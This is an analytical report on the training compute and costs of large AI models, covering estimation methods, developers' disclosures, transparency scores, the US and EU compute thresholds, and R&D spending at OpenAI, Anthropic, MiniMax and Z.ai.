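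### Why the method fails for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) in effect measures how far off an estimate of compute from test scores would be for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It fits a curve of score against compute to OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then uses the curve to find the compute that o1's score would imply. On GPQA Diamond, that is about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's probable base model.

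Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training most likely added less than 20 percent to the compute used for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, that would put o1 at about 4.6×10^25 at most. An estimate from o1's test score would be 3.4×10^26, about 9 times the GPT-4o figure. That ratio is uncertain, partly because Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o also comes from test scores.

A reasoning model also has no single score to put on the curve, because its score depends on how long it is allowed to think. Epoch AI found that extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. It attributed the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in roughly equal parts to the new training and the longer thinking. Longer thinking while answering can raise a model's score, but it does not add to the training compute.

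Dividing every estimate by 10 would not correct for all this, because the right correction depends on which tests are in the sample. Reasoning helped a great deal on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and hardly at all on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI therefore gives no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It infers only that they probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because their developers had the hardware and probably built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

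## What developers published and what the law required

Of the eight developers behind the ten models below, only Meta published a figure for training compute. In the table, P marks a figure the developer published, D one calculated from published figures, and E an outsider's estimate. A dash means there is no independent figure. Token counts derived from estimates of a model's compute and size are left out because they add no information. "Weights" means a trained model's parameters.

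| Model (developer) | Weights released | Chips | Duration | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Yes | Up to 16,384 H100s (P) | At least 78 days (D) | 15.6 trillion (P) | 3.8×10^25 (P) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Yes | 2,048 H800s (P) | 54 days (D) | 14.8 trillion (P) | 3.3×10^24 (D) |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Yes | 1,536 to 6,144 H100s (P) | About 96 days (D) | 9 trillion (P) | 1.8×10^25 (D) |
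| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | Yes | — | — | 18 trillion (P) | 7.9×10^24 (D) |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | Later | About 8,000 H100s (P) | — | — | 1.2–3.0×10^25 (E) |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | No | Up to 100,000 H100s (P) | Up to 125 days (E) | — | 1.2–4.6×10^26 (E) |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | No | 40,000–100,000 H100s (E) | 90–165 days (E) | — | 1.2–5.6×10^26 (E) |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | — | — | — | 1–5×10^25 (E) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | — | — | — | 2–4×10^25 (E) |
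| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | No | — | — | — | 0.7–3.5×10^25 (E) |

For the first four models, developers published eight of the sixteen figures, and another six follow from what they published. For the other six models, developers published two of the twenty-four figures, both of them counts of xAI's chips.

The first four are also the models whose weights anyone could download from the start. Releasing weights reveals the parameter count, because anyone can measure the files, and the architecture, because users need it to run the model. The developer then has less to protect, but nothing forces it to disclose more. xAI released Grok-2 without a token count, and Alibaba never disclosed which chips it used for Qwen2.5.

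### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In its May 2024 edition, fourteen developers together earned 51 percent of the available points on compute, up from 17 percent the previous October, and 34 percent on data, up from 20 percent. The scores rose partly because the researchers had started asking companies to fill in reports, and six companies used them to disclose something new about how much compute they had used.

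The scores then fell. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report an average of 26 percent on compute. They split data into two main topics, and companies averaged 31 percent on how they acquire it and 15 percent on its properties, such as size and mix of languages. Nvidia declined to take part. The other seven developers scored as follows:

| Developer (model scored) | Compute | Data acquisition | Data properties |
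|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1) | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 22% | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 11% | 33% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 26% | 31% | 15% |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 100 percent on compute and raised the average. The other eleven companies averaged 12 percent.

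The drop from 51 to 26 percent overstates how much companies changed, because the index changed too. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

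Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the training compute of its model in 2024 but not of its next one. Meta had the best-documented large training run of 2024, but a year later it issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, and its overall score fell by 29 points.

Developers also earn credit on the index for stating a figure, not for publishing the numbers needed to calculate it. Wan and colleagues list only IBM and Writer as disclosing the compute of the final training run, although readers can calculate V3's with one multiplication from the parameter and token counts DeepSeek published. A developer with a low score on compute may therefore still have published enough for outsiders to work out the figure.

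Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute came from the developers that disclosed the least. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. In December 2026, Our World in Data found that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

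### Why developers stay silent

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data, and that companies may treat compute as a competitive advantage. The lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, are a strong reason to hide where the text came from but a poor reason to hide total tokens or FLOP, because those totals don't identify any books. Meta published its token count while authors were suing it over its training data.

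Competition explains more of developers' secrecy about parameter and token counts. A rival that knows a model's active parameters and training tokens can see how the developer split its compute budget between model size and data. It can also estimate the cost of serving the model and compare that with the price. OpenAI published both counts for GPT-3 in 2020, when it had little to sell. It withheld them for GPT-4 in 2023, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models.

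The security argument is harder to assess. Detailed training methods could help a hostile state or a careless developer build a similar model, but knowing that a run took 3×10^25 FLOP wouldn't help much. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold some information, yet both disclose how they protect their weights from theft, where secrecy would seem to matter more.

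Other companies gave weaker excuses for not taking part in the index. One said this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three top scorers all sell to businesses. Another said its team was too busy.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. That is reasonable but incomplete. IBM's perfect score on compute was for a family of small models, and IBM published what it took to train one with 8 billion parameters. A company gives away less by describing a model of that size than by describing one that rivals are trying to match.

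### Why some of them talk

The details that developers published tend to flatter them. Meta described how it kept 16,384 GPUs working together, and DeepSeek described how little it needed to match Meta's model. xAI talked about the size of Colossus and how fast it was built. Nvidia reported the utilisation of chips it sells, and Google, which rents out its TPUs, reported how rarely failures held up its training. Amodei made his remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an essay where he argued that DeepSeek's low costs were not unusual.

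Developers probably also publish to build a reputation among researchers. People who build careers on published work may prefer an employer that lets them publish, and a company with fewer customers has more to gain from being known for good engineering. The evidence for a recruiting motive is mostly indirect, and such a motive doesn't explain why Meta published so much less about Llama 4.

Developers choose which figures to publish, so the published figures are a skewed sample. Two of the four well-documented runs took less than 10^25 FLOP, while the two largest runs, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, have no published total. Averaging only the published and derived figures gives 1.7×10^25 FLOP for a large run of 2024, about half of what Meta used and perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI and xAI used.

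### American rules: 10^26 FLOP

No American or EU rule that applied in 2024 required developers to publish any of the figures in the first table. Several laws have since set thresholds in FLOP, but they are mostly about safety and use compute only to determine who has to comply.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Who receives information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | US Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
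| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 | US Commerce Department, through export licences | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, with a few items public | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The public and a state office | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The public and a state office | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

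President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the weights and the model's safety test results. The reports were not public. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 while the order was in force, and xAI finished pretraining Grok-3 about two weeks before President Trump revoked it. The department may hold figures for both runs that outsiders can only estimate.

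The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000 H100s in Colossus have a combined peak of 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s in BF16, just under the threshold, and 2.0×10^20 in FP8, about twice the threshold. Since the order referred to the theoretical maximum, the FP8 figure presumably applied, and about 50,500 H100s would have been enough to reach it.

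The Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days, used the same 10^26 threshold to define the "controlled models" whose weights companies could not freely send abroad. Kumar and Manning (2025) wrote in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that two publicly available models exceeded the threshold in April 2025.

California's SB 53 now does some of what the federal order did. It requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about each new model when they release it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan. The law does not require developers to publish how much compute they used.

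Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, highlights that the law counts the original training run and later rounds of training together. The commentary also cites an Illinois act that explicitly covers a model's development, but notes that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin when a company deploys the model.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's. As of December 2026, no developer has yet had to comply with it.

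### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses a "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The second condition matters because companies plan their computing in advance. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a developer should estimate its total compute before starting a large run and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but if the Commission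 disagrees, the extra duties still apply.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes training compute and training time. They must give it to the authorities on request and provide a shorter version to companies that build on the model. Developers of free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from both requirements. The public receives a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains, but no compute figure.

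According to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade-secret protection. Even a complete list wouldn't reliably show which training runs exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate a model below that threshold and a developer can win an exemption for one above it.

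These duties began in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. All ten models in the first table predate the duties, so developers could have sold them in Europe throughout 2024 and 2025 without filing their compute.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not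 published the full list.

Huxiu also sees a gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it is unclear whether the duties cover a very large model that a company does not release. The rule on notifying the Commission early doesn't fully close that gap, since it helps only when the developer intends to release the model.

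Technology companies have lobbied to raise the threshold. When the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, the trade group CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, complained that the proposal left an "outdated compute threshold" in place (Euronews, 2025). The amendments became law as Regulation 2026/1744 in July 2026, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the eight most important changes, and none concerns the threshold.

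### When the estimate is near the line

An error of a factor of two in a compute estimate can change whether the law applies to a model near a threshold, but it hardly matters for a model at 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates from test scores that Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained with 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. But the method's typical error is a factor of 2.2, which gives a range from 7.3×10^24 to 3.5×10^25, so the model may have been below the threshold. If the factor of 2.2 is treated as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the spread in Epoch AI's seven tests of the method, the chance that the model exceeded the threshold is about 72 percent. For that chance to be 95 percent, an estimate would have to reach 3.7×10^25, slightly below the estimate for GPT-4o (3.8×10^25) and slightly above the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6×10^25).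 These percentages are rough because they are based on only seven tests.

Gemini is one of several such cases. Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but couldn't rule out that they had passed it. It labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", and two of those are for Grok-2 and Grok-3. Seven of the 14 "low-precision" estimates are under 2.2×10^25, so those models would fall below the threshold if Epoch had overestimated their compute by a factor of 2.2.

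GPT-4.5 is the difficult case for the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because the estimate based on the number of chips and days of training is above it, while the estimate based on test scores is below it.

Developers know their own inputs and don't face errors of this size, but their estimates can still fall near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could record a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP as anything from 7×10^24 to 1.3×10^25. Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9×10^24, is in that range. It was probably below the threshold, since adding 10 percent for attention brings it only to 8.7×10^24.

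DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, is even closer to the threshold. The six-operation rule gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which is 3 percent below it. For a model this close, the rules about what to count matter more than the accuracy of the measurement. Attention added about 13 percent to the count for DeepSeek-V3, and an addition a third as large would put V4-Pro over the threshold, even before post-training is counted.

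A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, because the largest runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. If trends continued, they expected about 165 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI likewise wrote that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time.

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year. But a regulator without access to developers' records would need two uncertain figures, one for the model in question and one for the largest run. As of December 2026, the highest figure in Our World in Data is an estimate of about 9.4×10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

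## What a run cost and what developing the model cost

The cost of a training run is commonly measured in three ways. For Llama 3.1 405B, renting the GPU-hours would have cost about $62 million. Depreciation on the chips Meta already owned, plus electricity, comes to about $36 million, and buying the GPUs, servers and network comes to about $650 million. All three leave out the research that precedes a run. In 2024, OpenAI seems to have spent about nine times as much on that and other research as on the final runs.

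### Three prices for Llama 3.1 405B

The rental price is the simplest:

cost ≈ GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which comes to $62 million at $2 an hour, the rate behind DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. The hourly price covers the chip, the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit, so these don't have to be estimated separately. Meta's run would have cost $46 million at $1.50 an hour and $93 million at $3. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers could pay well below list prices. They therefore used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for models that took only weeks to train.

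Meta owned its GPUs. An owner pays for a chip once, and the chip then loses value as better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues charge each run for the value lost while it lasts (accountants call this amortisation), in two steps:

value at start = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

cost of the run ≈ value at start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.14 comes from the growth in GPU performance per dollar, which rises by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 38 percent, a year. A chip therefore loses about 28 percent of its value each year. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the yearly loss into a rate that works for short runs.

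The purchase price has to include the server and network as well as the chip. In the data Cottier and colleagues collected, a complete server cost about 1.64 times as much as its GPUs, and the network between servers accounted for another 19 percent of the cluster's total price. An H100 bought for $20,000 therefore costs about $40,000 once installed.

If Meta started the run a year after H100s became available, each installed GPU was worth about $29,000 by then. The run used 3,520 GPU-years, for which the formula gives a cost of $33 million. This means the 16,384 GPUs, worth $475 million in total, lost about 7 percent of their value in 78 days.

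Electricity adds little to the cost of the run. Each installed H100 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75 percent of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10 percent in the largest companies' data centres. On these assumptions, the run used 36 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $3 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

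| Method | Calculation | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | 30.84 million GPU-hours × $2 | $62 million |
| Lost value plus energy | $33 million + $3 million | $36 million |
| Purchase | 16,384 GPUs × $40,000 | $655 million |

The owner's cost comes to $1.17 per GPU-hour. The remaining 83 cents of the rental price has to cover the building, the cloud company's staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and profit.

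Purchase prices are much higher because a cluster can still be used after any one run ends. At $20,000 each, 100,000 H100s, the number xAI first installed in Memphis, cost $2 billion, or about $4 billion with servers and networking. Renting enough H100 time for a run of 3.0×10^26 FLOP, the most likely size for Grok-3, would cost about $420 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The rental figure is the better measure of the resources Grok-3 used, but someone had to raise the money for the cluster before the run could start.

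### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Cottier and colleagues applied the owner's method to 41 models released by the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. The two most expensive were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, counting only the final run.

The GPT-4 figure can be reproduced from the leaked account of that run. Running 25,000 A100s for 95 days takes 57 million GPU-hours. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $31,000 with its share of the server and network. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the chips had already lost over 40 percent of their value when training began. The formula then gives about $37 million for the hardware, and electricity brings the total to $40 million. This confirms the arithmetic, but any error in the leaked number of GPU-hours would cause a proportional error in the cost.

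Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-4, yet its estimated cost is lower because Google makes its own chips. Google has never sold these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what one costs. Their low estimate for a TPU v4 was $2,203, the cost of manufacturing it, and their high estimate was $12,119, the price of an equally fast GPU. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, which is roughly a third of the price of the similarly fast A100. With the high estimate, Gemini Ultra's run would have cost around $70 million, more than GPT-4's.

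Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough. Their 90 percent interval for a model trained on GPUs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. For models trained on TPUs, it runs from 0.2 to 5 times. Doubling the depreciation rate to 0.3 raised the estimates by only 30 percent on average, because chips that lose value faster are also worth less when the run starts.

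The estimates could be checked against reported costs for only two models, both small by 2024 standards. Meta recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, or $1.98 million in all. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the owner's method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the project's €3 million grant and the final run's share of the energy imply a cost of $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million and the owner's method $0.8 to $0.9 million. The owner's method was too low both times, which is a reason to treat its $40 million estimate for GPT-4 as nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top.

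The growth rate of training costs is more certain than the cost of any single run, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change it. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. An earlier version of the paper, which people still quote, gave a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on rental prices give nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the rate to about 3-fold, which suggests that the guesses about Google's chips lower the main figure.

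Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so the cost of each operation roughly halved every year. Better chips account for only part of that drop. The 38 percent yearly improvement is for 32-bit arithmetic, and the move to 16-bit formats probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Why people quote higher figures for GPT-4

Most of the other figures in circulation for GPT-4 are compatible with $40 million, because they cover different things.

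| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, lost hardware value plus energy | $40 million |
| Final run, at cloud rental prices | $78 million |
| All development, lost hardware value only | $90 million |
| All development, with energy and staff | about $140–190 million |
| Buying the training cluster | $800 million |

The $78 million comes from Stanford's 2024 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field that Epoch AI helped prepare. The Index used rental prices, which Cottier and colleagues found to be about twice the owner's cost on average. For Gemini Ultra the gap is much wider, $191 million against $30 million, because Google's cloud customers pay far more for a TPU than it costs Google. Both figures are valid, since $191 million is roughly what an outside customer would have had to pay Google for the same chip-hours.

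OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. He didn't say what that included, but the figure fits the fourth row of the table well.

To get from the final run to the whole of development, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for that factor is thin:

- Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14 percent as much compute as the main run, and failed runs and other experiments must have added to that.
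- About 63 percent of the compute for BLOOM went to smaller models.
- Meta's team put the total for OPT-175B at roughly twice the cost of its largest run.

Cottier and colleagues then added the researchers' pay. They counted the contributors listed in each model's paper (25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini), guessed how much of their time those people had spent on the model, and multiplied by typical pay of about $330,000 a year, including shares. For most models they assumed 20 percent of each contributor's time, with a range of 5 to 80 percent.

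Across GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The earlier version gave 67 percent as the upper end for hardware. Excluding equity, staff made up 19 to 33 percent. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share. Cottier and colleagues think this is unusual, because its chips cost Google little and its list of contributors was very long.

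The last two rows before the purchase price depend on all these guesses. The $140–190 million figure is $90 million divided by the range of hardware shares. It leaves out the data centre buildings, the cost of acquiring training data and the interest on any loans.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's development costs from the company's total spending on compute in 2024, rather than by starting with a single model and adding its experiments. It put R&D compute at about $5 billion and serving users at $1.8 billion. Of the R&D total, it attributed about $500 million to the final runs of released models and the other $4.5 billion or so to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

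OpenAI has not published these numbers. They come from documents that it showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. The press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, total R&D compute would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8 percent instead of 10. With no spreading, the total would be $4 billion and the share 13 percent.

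Epoch AI points out that OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost a great deal of money, which fits compute bills of this size. That supports the total but doesn't confirm how much of it went to research. The $1.8 billion for serving users presumably excludes what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

The $500 million is the least certain figure, since GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it and could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would still have accounted for only about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

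### The same pattern in two Chinese companies

Figures from one company in one year are limited evidence. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, shifting the period by a quarter because developers pay for a model some months before its release.

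| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. The exact shares are less certain because the companies disclosed only their R&D spending. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from FLOP, assuming utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for most training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

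MiniMax's figure looks especially uncertain. It depends heavily on the training cost of one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on video. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, the total for the full twelve months must be higher than $141 million and the final runs' share lower than 22.6 percent.

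Z.ai's disclosed amount covers only compute bought from other companies, and counting the cost of its own machines would also lower the share.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their money on final runs, since they can copy what the leaders have already found to work. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai, also behind the frontier, has a share much like OpenAI's. With only three companies and errors this large, the data neither confirm nor refute the idea.

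These shares are in dollars. Final runs would have a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use GPUs less efficiently. For example, if final runs reached 35 percent utilisation and everything else 15 percent, final runs that took a tenth of the money would account for about a fifth of the operations.

Even so, the results fit poorly with the factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4. A factor of 2.2 means that the final run takes 45 percent of the compute, and their upper limit of 4 means 25 percent. All three companies fall below 25 percent. This is partly because a company's R&D budget includes research unrelated to any particular released model. But the factor is also based on models from 2020 to 2022, when developers had fewer ideas to test at scale. For a large model of 2024, doubling the final run's compute probably underestimates the total.

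### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which reports the company's own figures rather than outsiders' estimates. That puts its 2024 spending at about $2.4 billion for research and serving users together, a little over a third of what OpenAI seems to have spent.

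Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reports from the same document that revenue rose 1,088 percent in 2025, to $4.6 billion, and that the operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion. Revenue in 2024 must therefore have been about $390 million and operating expenses about $3.4 billion. Compute took roughly 70 percent of those expenses. (Headlines about the prospectus often led with a $42 billion loss for 2025. About $34 billion of that was an accounting charge on financing that could turn into shares, and Anthropic never spent it.)

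The final run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably cost $30 million to $48 million, or 1 to 2 percent of the $2.4 billion. This share isn't comparable with OpenAI's 10 percent because Anthropic also trained other models and served customers in 2024.

The prospectus can also be used to check the kind of press reports that Epoch AI relied on for OpenAI. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used articles in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025. The sum, $6.8 billion, was only 7 percent below the amount in the prospectus. Its estimate of total expenses was less accurate, at $9.7 billion against $12.65 billion, partly because Epoch AI started from a measure of losses that excludes depreciation. Press reports of compute spending may therefore be more accurate than their reputation suggests, at least near the end of the year they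 describe, though the documents behind the OpenAI figures were three months older.

Epoch AI's breakdown also covers the two Chinese companies:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

At MiniMax and Z.ai, where staff costs are known separately, staff account for 25 and 28 percent of combined spending on staff and R&D compute, just below the range Cottier and colleagues found for their four models. However, both companies mostly rent their compute, and the same compute comes out about twice as expensive at rental prices as when it is costed as owned hardware, which lowers the staff share.

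Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That is about four times its spending in all of 2024, although a growing share goes to serving paying customers.

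The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to the summary in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If most of those payments were for compute, OpenAI spent at least twice as much on compute in 2025 as Epoch AI estimates it spent in 2024.

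## Who could afford a run of this size

In 2024, a company could rent the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP for about $14 million. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, the run takes 7 million H100-hours, and $2 was a normal price per hour. Finishing in three months takes about 3,250 H100s. Thousands of companies could have paid $14 million, but only about eleven released a model trained at that scale during the year. Most of the others lacked a research budget several times larger than the price of the run, a supplier willing to commit thousands of GPUs, or engineers who could keep the GPUs working together.

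### Eleven developers

Of the 33 models that Epoch AI believed had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, 17 came out in 2024. They came from eleven developers in four countries. The table gives one model for each developer.

| Developer | Country | Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Did it pass 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Yes |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8×10^25 | Yes |
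| OpenAI | United States | GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | Very likely |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 | Very likely |
| xAI | United States | Grok-2 | 3.0×10^25 | Very likely |
| Google | United States | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6×10^25 | Likely |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2.5×10^25 | Likely |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6×10^25 | Likely |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1×10^25 | Likely |
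| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 1.1×10^25 | Uncertain |
| Inflection | United States | Inflection-2.5 | 1.0×10^25 | Doubtful |

Google opened Gemini 1.0 Ultra to the public in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.0×10^25 FLOP. That model places Google among the companies that could afford a run of this size, even without counting Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Inflection has the weakest claim to a run of this size. The company said that Inflection-2.5 took 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0×10^25 because Inflection had reported that amount for its previous, weaker model. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, the month the model came out, leaving one fewer independent developer on the list.

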